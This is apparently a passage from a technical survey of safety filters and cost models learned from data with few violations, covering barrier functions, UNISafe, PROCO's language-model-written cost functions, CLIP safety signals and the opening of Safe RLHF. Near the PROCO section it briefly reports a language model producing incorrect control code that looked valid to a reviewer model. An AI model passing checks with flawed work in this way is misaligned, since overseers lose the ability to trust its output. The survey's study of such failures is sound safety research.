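Violations rose in all five tasks, and by nearly six times in one. A network can predict reward accurately and still be wrong about how it changes from one state to the next, which is what the optimality conditions depend on. Training the network to also match the slope of the true reward removed much of the increase in most tasks. But this requires the true slope, which the learner would not have if the reward were unknown.

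## Safety filters that treat unfamiliar states as unsafe

A learner can infer a danger from an expert's detour only if it knows what the expert wanted. A simpler rule, which doesn't require that knowledge, is to treat a state as unsafe if nothing in the data resembles it. This rule classifies the northern edge of the plateau as dangerous because nobody has driven there, but it also classifies every harmless meadow that nobody has visited as dangerous.

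Researchers have built this rule into safety filters, which check each action that another policy proposes and replace it if it looks unsafe. A filter needs no information about the task, so one filter can protect many policies.

### Barrier functions

Refusing to enter an unfamiliar state on the next step is not enough, because a fast robot may already be unable to stop. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, use a tool from control theory that takes this into account. A *barrier function* $B$ gives each state $x$ a number, which is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. Every safe state must also have at least one action $u$ for which

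$$\dot{B}(x,u) + \gamma(B(x)) \ge 0 .$$

Here $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under that action, and $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0) = 0$. So $B$ may fall quickly while it is large, but it must stop falling by the time it reaches zero. A robot that starts in the safe set and always takes an action that meets this condition will never leave it.

The robot heading straight for the cliff can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. If $d$ is its distance from the edge and $v$ its speed, a suitable barrier function is $B = d - v^2/2$, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. With $\gamma(B) = B$ and a speed of 2 metres per second, the robot may still coast at four metres from the edge, but it must brake with at least half its strength at three metres and at full strength at two. At 1.5 metres $B$ is −0.5, so the function correctly marks this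 infeasible state as unsafe.

The filter picks the allowed action closest to the one that the policy proposed:

$$\min_{u}\; \lVert u - \pi_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{B}(x,u) + \gamma(B(x)) \ge 0 ,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy under protection. At three metres it would therefore slow the robot down without taking over completely.

An engineer can write $B$ by hand for a known cliff. Castañeda and colleagues wanted to learn $B$ from only camera images and safe demonstrations, treating a state as safe if it was similar to those in the demonstrations.

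### Unsafe examples made from unlikely actions

Safe demonstrations alone would let the network make $B$ positive everywhere, so the method creates its own unsafe examples. It first trains a model of how likely the demonstrators were to take each action in each state. For a demonstrated state, it then draws random actions and keeps those to which the model assigns a very low probability. A learned dynamics model predicts the state each of these actions would lead to one step later, and the method labels those predicted states unsafe.

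If the demonstrators always turned away three metres from the cliff, the method treats driving on as unlikely and labels the state slightly closer to the edge as unsafe. It would also label a harmless path beside a tree as unsafe if every demonstrator happened to pass the tree on the other side. Unlike the methods that infer constraints, it doesn't test whether the demonstrators gave anything up by avoiding a state.

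The demonstrations must not contain infeasible states. Recordings in which a person stops the robot at the last moment would violate this requirement, because they would make rushing towards an obstacle look familiar. For one of their tests, the researchers drove a simulated car by hand to make sure no recording included a car already bound to hit a wall.

They compared the barrier function with two simpler filters that look only one step ahead. One refuses unlikely actions, and the other refuses actions on which an ensemble of dynamics models disagrees. The table gives the share of time spent in violation, using the best of three thresholds for each simpler filter:

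| Filter | Robot in a room with an obstacle | Car in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Refuses unlikely actions | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Refuses actions with ensemble disagreement | 42.9% | 78.6% |

The filter that rejects unlikely actions came closest, but it changed the proposed actions 1.7 times as much in the room and 2.7 times as much in the corridor. It also had access to the simulator's true state. Castañeda and colleagues' results are good for a method trained without examples of violations, although each figure comes from only 20 short runs in a very simple environment. They offer no formal guarantee, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at sampled points.

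The invented unsafe states also form a thin shell close around the demonstrated ones, because one step in the room lasted only 0.02 seconds. No states beyond the shell are labeled safe or unsafe, so the value of $B$ there depends on how the network extrapolates, and the filter has to keep the robot from ever crossing the shell.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) shows a different problem with the shell. If demonstrated states lie close together, an unlikely action from one can lead to a state near another, so the same region is labeled both safe and unsafe. In a test that required avoiding the ground, a simulated drone using the barrier function trained on unlikely actions had a collision rate of 66% and reached the goal only 3% of the time.

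Yang and Sibai instead infer a constraint function from the expert's detours, using a controller that ignores safety in place of a known reward. They label new simulated runs with this function, then train the barrier function on them. This lowered the drone's collision rate to 17% and raised its success rate to 77%. With the true labels, the collision rate was 1.5% and the success rate was 98%. On an easier task, balancing a pendulum, the collision rate was 2.8% when the labels came from unlikely actions and 0.2% when they came from inferred constraints.

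They expect conflicting labels to be less of a problem when many numbers describe each state, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Castañeda and colleagues prevented nearly all violations after compressing each image of the room into three numbers. The newer method also needs more information: the exact equations of motion and a controller that shows what the expert would have done without the danger. It keeps part of the original rule, since it can still treat places the expert never went near as unsafe.

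### A world model that imagines false safety

The equations of motion are hard to write down for tasks such as pulling a block out of a tower. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model instead. Its system, UNISafe, compresses camera images into a list of numbers $z$, called a latent state, and predicts how $z$ changes with each action. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labeled failures, is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

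The filter then learns a value for each state by imagining what could happen next. In its simplest form, this value is

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z')\big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. A cost critic adds up future costs, but $V$ records the single worst moment that the robot cannot avoid. If $V$ is negative, the robot has failed or is certain to. The filter allows an action if the value of the predicted next state is above a small threshold, and otherwise hands control to a fallback policy trained to keep $V$ high.

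These filters depend on the world model predicting futures correctly. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that has to avoid a circular area and a rectangular one. The training images never showed the car inside the rectangle. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into it, the car vanished from the rectangle and reappeared in a safe place. The classifier would correctly label that last image safe, but the violation would be missed because the world model had replaced a dangerous state with a familiar one.

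Optimistic extrapolation can occur because the predicted state always looks ordinary, as well as because a classifier falls back on its base rate. In that case, checking whether the predicted state looks unfamiliar helps little. Seo and colleagues tested this with 1,000 safe runs that never entered the forbidden area. A filter that checked only the predicted state detected 56% of unsafe states, while one that checked the current state and action together detected 87%.

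UNISafe's own measure caught 95%. It trains an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state, each giving a mean and a spread. If $f_1, \dots, f_K$ are their predictions and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the disagreement is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(f_k).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the randomness that each network expects in the world. What remains is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. For two networks that predict a single number with the same spread $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the version of entropy that UNISafe uses gives

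$$u = -\ln \frac{1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}}{2}.$$

Suppose both networks predict the robot's position with a spread of 0.1 metres. If they agree on the mean, $u$ is 0. If their means are 0.4 metres apart, $u$ is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69. With a spread of 1 metre, the same gap gives a $u$ of only 0.02, because randomness alone could explain the gap.

UNISafe combines this disagreement with the failure classifier in one margin:

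$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most disagreement the filter allows and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose the classifier gives the northern edge a safe score of 0.8, but $u = 0.67$. With $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the combined margin is −0.37, so the filter treats the step as a failure. The filter computes $V$ from this margin, so it also learns to avoid states from which an unfamiliar step is inevitable. The ensemble filter that Castañeda and colleagues tested did not look ahead in this way, which may partly explain why it performed so badly.

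### What the calibration guarantees

The filter's behaviour depends heavily on $\epsilon$. In the test with 1,000 safe runs, raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states caught from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased that share only to 96% and raised false alarms from 7% to 15% of safe states.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration, which uses examples that the model has not trained on. For Jenga, they held out 30 recorded runs. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of the steps stayed below, and they took the 28th smallest of these levels as $\epsilon$. If a new run comes from the same source as these 30, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps will be below $\epsilon$.

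This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't bound missed violations, because the calibration uses no unfamiliar examples. If the five networks agree about a step over the northern edge, $u$ will be low and the guarantee will still hold. The guarantee also covers only the disagreement threshold, not errors in the value function and fallback policy that the filter relies on.

Another experiment with the car shows how much the rule helps when violations are scarce. The training data contained 1,000 careful runs and a varying number of random ones, some of which entered the forbidden area. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that a filter classifies correctly:

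| Random runs | Unsafe states in the data | Failure labels only | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When the data contained no violations, the filter that relied on failure labels did no better than one that labels every state safe. UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, scored 0.84 when trained on the same recordings. Once about 9% of the states were unsafe, the two filters were equally accurate, so treating unfamiliar states as dangerous no longer helped.

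The researchers had to make one exception for the region outside the mapped area. The car could safely escape there, but the filter would have treated this as a failure because everything there was unfamiliar. They used the car's true position to switch off the penalty in that region. A real robot would rarely have such a correction available.

### Blocks and a Jenga tower

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe runs, except in the version trained on safe data, which used 1,500 successful ones. Two other filters used conservative losses, which lower the safety value of actions unlike those in the data. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

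| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Failure labels only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Safe data only | 28% | 71% | 1% | 14% |
| Conservative loss, recorded data | 33% | 63% | 4% | 2% |
| Conservative loss, recorded and imagined data | 41% | 47% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures and had the highest rate of safe success, but it intervened in about 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the filter that used only failure labels. One of the conservative filters intervened even more often without reducing failures overall, so frequent intervention is not enough. The safe-data result suggests that unfamiliarity alone is a weak signal in a task this complicated, and that known failures are still useful.

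A version of UNISafe that did not separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness had slightly fewer failures, at 18%, but ran out of time in 28% of runs. Separating the two mainly helped the robot finish its task.

UNISafe's advantage grew when the researchers changed the blocks' size, weight and friction. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations failed 58% of the time without a filter, 62% with the filter based on failure labels, and 31% with UNISafe. This suggests that a filter can increase failures when it relies on an inaccurate world model.

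Seo and colleagues then tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga, which has to extract a block and place it on top without toppling the tower. They had 720 recordings, of which 90 were failures. For the main test, they replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had fallen, with a filter checking each action. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter based on failure labels. UNISafe's threshold for intervening was 0.05 and the other filter's was 0.2, but the higher threshold made the other filter more cautious than it would have been at 0.05.

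This is strong evidence that the method works outside a simulator, at least for the one tower layout the researchers tested, but replayed actions cannot show whether the robot would have finished its task. The researchers say that the model cannot reliably filter actions on a tower with an entirely different layout, though it can still detect that the layout is unfamiliar. If even the fallback action produces too much disagreement, the robot stops and waits for a person.

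### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A robot that never moves commits no violations, so a filter's low failure rate means little unless we also know how many safe actions it refused. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) attributes some of these refusals to the way a world model compresses images. If the compression discards an obstacle, a safe scene and a dangerous one can look identical to the filter, which then has to refuse an action in both or allow it in both.

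To measure this, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If only 40 of 100 safe examples share a cell with a single unsafe example, the overlap is 40%. Any filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 40 to block the unsafe one.

In their experiment, a ball moved through a maze containing a block that was visible only in the camera images. They compared three places to use the safety labels: in a classifier added to a finished world model, in the training of the world model itself, as UNISafe does, and in a separate image encoder. They set every filter to allow about 2% of unsafe actions:

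| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions allowed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Training of the world model | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The fourth column is the share of actions leading to a collision with the block that each filter allowed. The planner reached 72% of goals both with the separate encoder and without a filter, so the separate encoder prevented most collisions with little effect on the task. The other two filters stopped the planner before it reached most goals. The first could not detect the block. When the researchers moved only the block, making a safe action dangerous, the latent state barely changed.

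The filter refused more safe actions as the limit on missed dangers became stricter. When the world model was trained with labels, the filter refused 4% of safe actions if it was allowed to miss 20% of unsafe ones, 32% if it was allowed to miss 2%, and 64% if it was allowed to miss 0.2%. These filters learned from labeled dangers, and 17% of the recorded actions were unsafe. A filter that also refuses unfamiliar states would additionally refuse safe states that are missing from its data.

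Unlike UNISafe's, this calibration sets the threshold from labeled unsafe actions, so it limits the rate of missed violations. But a limit of $\delta$ requires at least $1/\delta - 1$ unsafe examples, or 49 for a limit of 2%. Mootz and colleagues used 598. The limit also holds only on average, over dangers like those in the calibration data. The first filter met it overall but allowed 15% of block collisions, and no such limit covers kinds of danger missing from the examples.

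### Task actions that the filter rarely practises

Even if the recordings cover the relevant situations, the filter may not have learned about the actions a robot will take in them. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that a filter's critic usually trains on imagined runs by its own fallback policy, which is trained only to stay safe. If the task is to pick up an open bag of sweets, the fallback policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic gets little training on dragging or lifting it, even though it must evaluate those actions once the filter is protecting a working robot.

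This is another kind of missing data, and it can cause both false alarms and missed dangers. Nakamura and colleagues address it by taking half of the critic's training experience from a policy that attempts the task. They tested this on a real robot arm by commanding it to lift the bag diagonally, which was unsafe. The filter trained without the added experience made erratic corrections, and the sweets spilled in 20% of trials. With the added experience, it usually cancelled the dangerous part of the movement and let the bag slide along the table.

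They also replaced the abrupt switch to a fallback policy with small corrections like those of a barrier function. The failure classifier's output has to change gradually as danger approaches for this to work, so they penalised sudden jumps. Over 60 attempts to pick up the bag, an unfiltered policy succeeded 38% of the time and spilled the sweets in the other 62%. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled in those attempts instead. The filter with small corrections also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%. Many of the failures under a cautious filter can therefore come from how it intervenes, and better corrections can prevent some of them.

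The method assumes that a policy for the task is available while the filter trains. A filter meant for any future policy would be trained without that policy, which could then take actions the critic was not trained on.

### When the ensemble is confidently wrong

UNISafe can detect what its networks haven't learned only if their predictions differ. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. The positions and steering commands are all familiar, so the networks make the same wrong prediction. They disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle.

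Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. At each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state $\hat{z}_t$ with the one inferred from the latest camera image, $z_t$. It uses recent errors to set a radius $q$ around the next prediction, then judges the proposed action by the worst value within that radius:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z).$$

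The radius starts at a calibrated maximum and then adapts to the world model's errors. The experiments aimed for 20% of errors to fall outside the radius, so the filter began with the 80th percentile of past errors. Each error outside the radius raises the percentile by 4 points, and each error inside lowers it by 1. The filter is therefore more cautious the worse the world model's recent predictions are. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

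They also tested the filters on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived about two thirds of a second late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. UNISafe did well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, since that action was unfamiliar, but it responded too little to the delayed images.

When researchers disturbed the world model in a simulated task with a fragile vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter. However, it repeatedly classified the arm's state as unfamiliar and often left the arm stuck. The adaptive filter completed the task more often than UNISafe, but it ran out of time more often than it had without the disturbance, partly because the task policy had not learned to resume after an intervention.

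However, the adaptive filter can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong. Its calibration limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often violations occur. These experiments also did not test it with few failures to learn from, since 1,286 of the 3,000 training runs with the vase were failures, as were 150 of the 500 with the tomato. A larger radius makes the filter more cautious only if $V$ is low somewhere inside it. If the robot has never learned what a cliff looks like, every state near its prediction may have a high value, and the filter could detect a prediction error and still let the robot drive on.

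## A cost function written by a language model and tested in imagined rollouts

A rule such as "stay at least a metre from any edge" covers the northern edge of the plateau even if no robot has ever fallen there. If the robot's state includes its distance to the nearest edge, one line of code can check the rule anywhere, without defaulting to the base rate of violations in the data. PROCO, a method by Xue and colleagues for datasets with few or no violations, uses a language model to write such code. It then uses a learned dynamics model to simulate how the robot might break the rule, and trains a cost critic on these imagined violations.

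### From a sentence to a threshold

The language model receives the safety rule in plain words, a description of what each number in the state means, and an instruction to write a Python function that returns 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. The function is meant to be slightly stricter than the rule.

PROCO then checks the function against data. The function must flag all 100 real violations that the researchers kept out of the training set, and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If the function fails, PROCO gives the language model the percentages flagged and has it try again, up to ten times. If no attempt passes, PROCO keeps the one that came closest.

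In one task, a robot has to push a box without coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar. Its sensors convert a distance of $d$ metres into a reading of $(3-d)/3$. OpenAI's o4-mini needed three attempts:

| Attempt | Flags hazards within | Flags pillars within | Safe data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Accepted |

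The language model added little knowledge of danger here, because the rule already gave the 0.3 metres and the feedback determined the margin. The language model had to find the right sensor readings and convert the distances, which a programmer could also do. Xue and colleagues agree that a human expert could write the function, and see the language model mainly as a way to save labour.

A walking robot with a speed limit needed a margin for a different reason. The state records only the speed at the end of each step, and the robot may have moved faster during the step. The function caught 98 of the 100 violations with a margin of 5% and 99 with a margin of 10%, so the language model raised the margin to 15%. Even a correct translation of a rule can therefore miss violations if the state does not contain the exact quantity that the rule limits.

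### One imagined step

To predict what follows from an action, PROCO trains seven networks on the safe recordings and keeps the best five. It starts from a recorded state, takes the action the current policy would choose, adds random noise, and predicts the next state. By default, the imagined run ends there. If the written function flags any of the five predictions, the step becomes an unsafe example for the critic. PROCO discards imagined runs that contain no violation. It also relabels the recorded data with the stricter function, which turns some safe states into unsafe examples.

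The critic's value, $Q_h(s,a)$, works like UNISafe's with the sign reversed, so a positive number means danger. Let $h(s)$ be positive if the written function flags state $s$ and negative otherwise. Let $V_i$ be the value of the robot's safest action in the next state that network $i$ predicts. For an imagined step, the critic's target is

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_1,\, \dots,\, V_5\}.$$

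The maximum selects the worst of the five predictions, unless the current state is already worse.

Suppose $h(s) = -1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the safest actions in the five predicted states have values of −0.8, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6 and 0.5. The worst value is 0.5, so the target is $-0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35$, which means danger. Using the average value, −0.48, would give a target of −0.53, which means safe. The ensemble in *Look Before You Leap* used an average, so one low danger score could keep an action from being blocked. In PROCO, one network that predicts a dangerous state is enough to mark an action as dangerous, but taking the worst prediction doesn't help if all five networks make the same mistake.

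The stricter function makes short imagined runs more useful. The earlier robot is 1.5 metres from the cliff and moving at 2 metres per second, so even at full braking it goes over after one second. If it chooses ten actions a second, the networks have to predict ten steps correctly before an imagined run contains the fall. If the written function flags everything within 1.4 metres of the edge, one step is enough. However, the function also flags a robot parked safely 1.4 metres away.

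### What the theorems assume

Xue and colleagues prove that the critic marks every infeasible state as unsafe if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and two assumptions hold. The first is that every infeasible state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, whatever the robot does. The second is that the true dynamics match one of the networks' predictions for every state and action. The second assumption is demanding for networks trained only on safe data, and the researchers acknowledge that such accuracy is rare. The proof also requires following every network's prediction at every step. Five networks and ten steps would produce $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, branches, whereas the experiments mostly used a single step.

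Another theorem allows for prediction errors. It assumes that the error per step is at most $\delta$, and that similar distributions of states have similar expected violations, with a constant $K$ that limits the difference. If $h$ is −1 for safe states and 1 for unsafe ones, and a violation is certain after $t$ steps, the bound becomes

$$Q_h(s,a) \ge \gamma^t (2 - tK\delta) - 1 .$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $K\delta = 0.1$, this lower limit is 0.81 for a violation one step away, 0.16 for five steps and −0.40 for ten. At ten steps, the theorem no longer guarantees that the critic will detect the danger.

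The researchers also prove, without assuming anything about the networks' accuracy, that adding PROCO to another algorithm never makes the critic switch a recorded state from unsafe to safe. That does not guarantee a safer policy, and violations increased in a few of the experiments. None of the theorems covers mistakes in the cost function that the language model writes. If the code leaves out a danger, imagined runs through that danger count as safe.

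### Seventeen tasks with the violations removed

The experiments used 17 simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In 12, a robot navigates among hazards, and in the other five it must stay below a speed limit. Xue and colleagues removed all the unsafe data from existing recordings except the 100 violations per task kept for checking. They then added PROCO to three algorithms, FISOR, LSPC and CAPS, that normally learn from many recorded violations.

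The table shows averages over the tasks. Rewards are scaled to the range found in the recordings. Costs are divided by 10, and a task counts as safe if its scaled cost is at most 1:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
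| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

Adding PROCO to FISOR cut FISOR's violations by 94%, from roughly 107 unsafe steps per run to six. The stated goal was zero, but "safe" here allows up to ten unsafe steps. Three of the 15 safe tasks had costs of 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, and each result averages only three training runs, so the number of safe tasks could easily change.

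CCAC uses deliberately pessimistic cost estimates, yet it had the highest average cost, so pessimism alone did not make up for the missing violations. Much of that average came from one task, HalfCheetah, but without that task it would still be 7.3.

The main drawback of PROCO is lost reward. In the navigation tasks, it lowered FISOR's average reward from 0.52 to 0.09, so many of these robots were probably safe partly because they barely attempted the task. The results were better in some of the speed-limit tasks. In the Ant task, PROCO reduced LSPC's cost from 11.44 to 0.16, while reward fell from 0.99 to 0.81. But in the Walker2d task, LSPC had no violations without PROCO and a cost of 2.08 with it.

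### How much the imagined steps add

Xue and colleagues also removed parts of the FISOR version one at a time:

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No imagined steps | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Recorded data not relabeled | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No noise in imagined actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Function not stricter than the rule | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No checks or feedback | 0.15 | 1.45 |
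| Imagined data also used for reward and policy | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Relabeling the recordings with the written function, without any imagined steps, reduced FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27, which is 93% of the reduction achieved when imagined steps were included. The imagined steps mattered more for getting tasks under the limit, raising the number of safe tasks from seven to 15.

Longer imagined runs made the navigation tasks much less safe. When the runs were lengthened from one step to five, the average cost on these tasks rose from 0.8 to 6.2, while the average on the speed-limit tasks stayed near 0.2. The researchers attribute the difference to the navigation tasks being harder to predict, which supports their argument for a strict function and short runs.

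The choice of language model had a smaller effect. The average cost was 0.60 with o4-mini, 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.97 with DeepSeek R1. Limiting feedback to five rounds raised the cost from 0.60 to 0.90.

When the researchers then restored 10% of the unsafe recordings, FISOR's cost was still about 7 without PROCO and 0.7 to 0.8 with it. When they restored all of them, PROCO still reduced violations but also lowered reward. PROCO's cost rose moderately as they restored more unsafe data, probably because the policy partly imitates the recorded actions.

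### What the written rule requires

PROCO needs someone who knows the danger well enough to describe it, and a state that contains the relevant quantities. If the robot's state gives only its coordinates, the code also needs a map that includes the northern edge. Tabbara and colleagues list robot failures that would be hard to express as a distance, such as spilling a liquid, destabilising a stack or putting something heavy on a fragile surface.

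The method also needs its 100 real violations. A function that misses 3% of violations would pass a single check on 100 of them only about 5% of the time, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Passing is therefore fairly good evidence of a low miss rate, if future violations resemble those 100. But the evidence is weaker if the language model revised its code several times to pass the same check. The experiment without feedback also removed the check on safe data, so it doesn't show how PROCO would perform with that check but without the 100 violations.

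Requiring the function to flag 10% to 30% of the safe data also assumes that the robots were sometimes driven near an edge. If the drivers always stayed far from every edge, a function with a sensible margin would flag none of their data. The feedback would then lead the language model to make the function stricter until it flagged ordinary driving.

A language model can also learn to get past a check. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes one model that turns verbal specifications into control code and another that reviews it. The researchers limited the exchange to two rounds because in longer exchanges the first model sometimes produced incorrect code that looked valid to the reviewer. PROCO improved with up to ten rounds, perhaps because it tests the code on data instead of asking another language model. For a simple rule, the exact code may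 not matter much. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model wrote several barrier functions for keeping a car in its lane, and the car followed the same path with each one.

Some earlier methods use language without writing code. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) has language models interpret a rule and predict costs directly. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) learns from runs paired with descriptions of the rules they broke, then divides the cost among the steps. It can handle rules about a whole run, but it needs recorded violations for training, and PROCO is meant to work without them.

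### Safety scores from images

PROCO cannot work from camera images, because its code must read named quantities from the state. A vision-language model could score the images instead, but its scores may also be too optimistic. Qu and colleagues therefore capped their model's safety score wherever the simulator's own risk signal was high, so their method still relied on another source of information about danger. The method had the lowest average cost in three of six groups of driving tasks.

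An option that takes less compute is CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) gave simulated cars a bonus when the view matched captions describing safe driving. In heavy traffic on a large map, the share of runs with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. In light traffic on a small map, it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%.

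*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reported that a CLIP danger score rises several steps before a collision and illustrated this with a single run of a racing simulation. When Tetteh and Fleming tested 360 runs of the same racing task, the danger score was lower on average before contact than at other times.

A follow-up, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), replaced the score that scales the bonus with a constant. The share of runs with very high cost was 28.1% without a bonus, 19.2% with the real score and 17.6% with the constant. The cars could therefore become safer without any information about danger from the current image. The real score fell about 20 steps before contact, but the fall was largest when hazards were far away, and negating the "safe" captions hardly changed it. The score seemed to measure how closely the view resembled the racetrack scene in the captions.

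### Choosing between actions

*SafeDojo* (2026) extends imagined violations to camera images by training robot policies in a video world model that also predicts collision risk. The accuracy such predictions need depends on the rule. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this with rules already written in code, such as not moving other objects by more than 5 millimetres. Before each action, a filter used the simulator as a perfect world model to check the robot's first choice. If that choice would break a rule, the filter compared 15 alternatives and, if none was safe, two simple fallback movements. On two sets of manipulation benchmarks, the filter raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points.

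Bolla then added errors to the objects' positions. A median error of about 3 millimetres removed 70% of the improvement on one set of tasks and 34% on another. A stricter rule might compensate for some of this error, as in PROCO, but would probably cause more false alarms.

Learned critics were good at recognising dangerous situations but poor at telling which actions in them were safe. Given a randomly chosen dangerous case and a safe one from different situations, the best critics ranked them correctly about 86% of the time. Given a dangerous action and a safe one in the same situation, they ranked them correctly only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A critic that was not given the proposed action recognised danger just as well, so the 86% mostly reflected how risky the situation was.

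Part of the reason may be that only 1,641 of the 46,202 training situations included both safe and unsafe options. PROCO has similar evidence in its favour. Its critic almost never labelled a recorded state safe when a critic trained on many real violations labelled it unsafe. This is good evidence that PROCO's critic recognises infeasible states, but it doesn't show how well the critic ranks the actions available in them.

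## Finding harmful answers to train a language model's cost model

A language model can write a cost function for a robot when the rule concerns quantities the robot's sensors measure. No sensor measures whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so developers train a cost function on answers that people have judged. Early chatbots produced plenty of harmful answers to train on, but a safer chatbot produces fewer, as the careful agent did in Pong.

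In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) recorded this decline over three rounds of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to earn a high predicted reward. Safe RLHF adds a cost model, a separate network that scores how harmful an answer is.

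### How the cost model scores an answer

Crowdworkers labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violations and self-harm. They also ranked answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Suppose they judged one answer more harmful than another, and the cost model gives the two answers scores of $C_1$ and $C_2$. The loss for this pair is

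$$-\ln \sigma(C_1 - C_2) \;-\; \ln \sigma(s_1 C_1) \;-\; \ln \sigma(s_2 C_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $s$ is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The comparison term favours a higher score for the more harmful answer. The two label terms fix the sign, so that harmful answers score above zero and safe ones below.

For example, suppose a harmful answer scores 1 and a safe one scores −2. The comparison term is 0.05 and the label terms add up to 0.44. If both scores rise by 3, the comparison term stays the same, but the label terms rise to 1.33 because the safe answer now scores above zero. A model trained on comparisons alone predicted the safety labels correctly only 55.4% of the time. When a model trained only on labels supplied the cost, the chatbot ended up much less harmless than it did with the combined loss.

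Ideally, every answer would score zero or less. That is hard to enforce, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0 .$$

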